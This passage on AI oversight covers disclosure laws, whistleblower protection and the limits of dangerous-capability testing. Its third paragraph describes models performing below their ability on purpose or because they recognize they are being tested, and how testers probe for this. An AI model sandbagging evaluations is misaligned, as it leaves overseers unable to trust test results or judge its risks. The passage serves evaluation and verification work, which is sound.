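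Disclosure rules can narrow this gap. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects employees who report such dangers. For a government-led AI project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, as well as reports at regular intervals, whenever computing power passes set levels, and whenever tests reveal worrying capabilities. Such rules still depend largely on what the developer has noticed.

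Tests can understate what a model can do. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts, a tester who lets it try once will usually see a failure, but a user who tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Clearer instructions or better tools may raise the success rate. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training, so a test result may soon be out of date, unlike a measurement of how enriched a uranium sample is.

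A model may also perform below its ability because of how its developers trained it, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. Testers can look for this by giving the model more attempts, better tools and extra training on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score suggests that the ability was already there, though some of the gain may come from new learning.

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is more reassuring when the testers tried harder to find them. If testers start with a 30 percent probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and their tests would reveal it 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4 percent. With weak tests that would reveal it only 40 percent of the time, the probability is still about 20 percent. A company that reports a low score without explaining how it tested the model therefore gives outsiders much less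 information than it may seem to.

Good tests might also expose a covert project. One of Scher's 28 proposals is to look for models that have improved more than their developer's declared work can explain. Samples revealed North Korea's undeclared plutonium work in a similar way. Inspectors know how fast plutonium decays, but nobody can predict a model's abilities from its training nearly as precisely, so an unexpected improvement would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.
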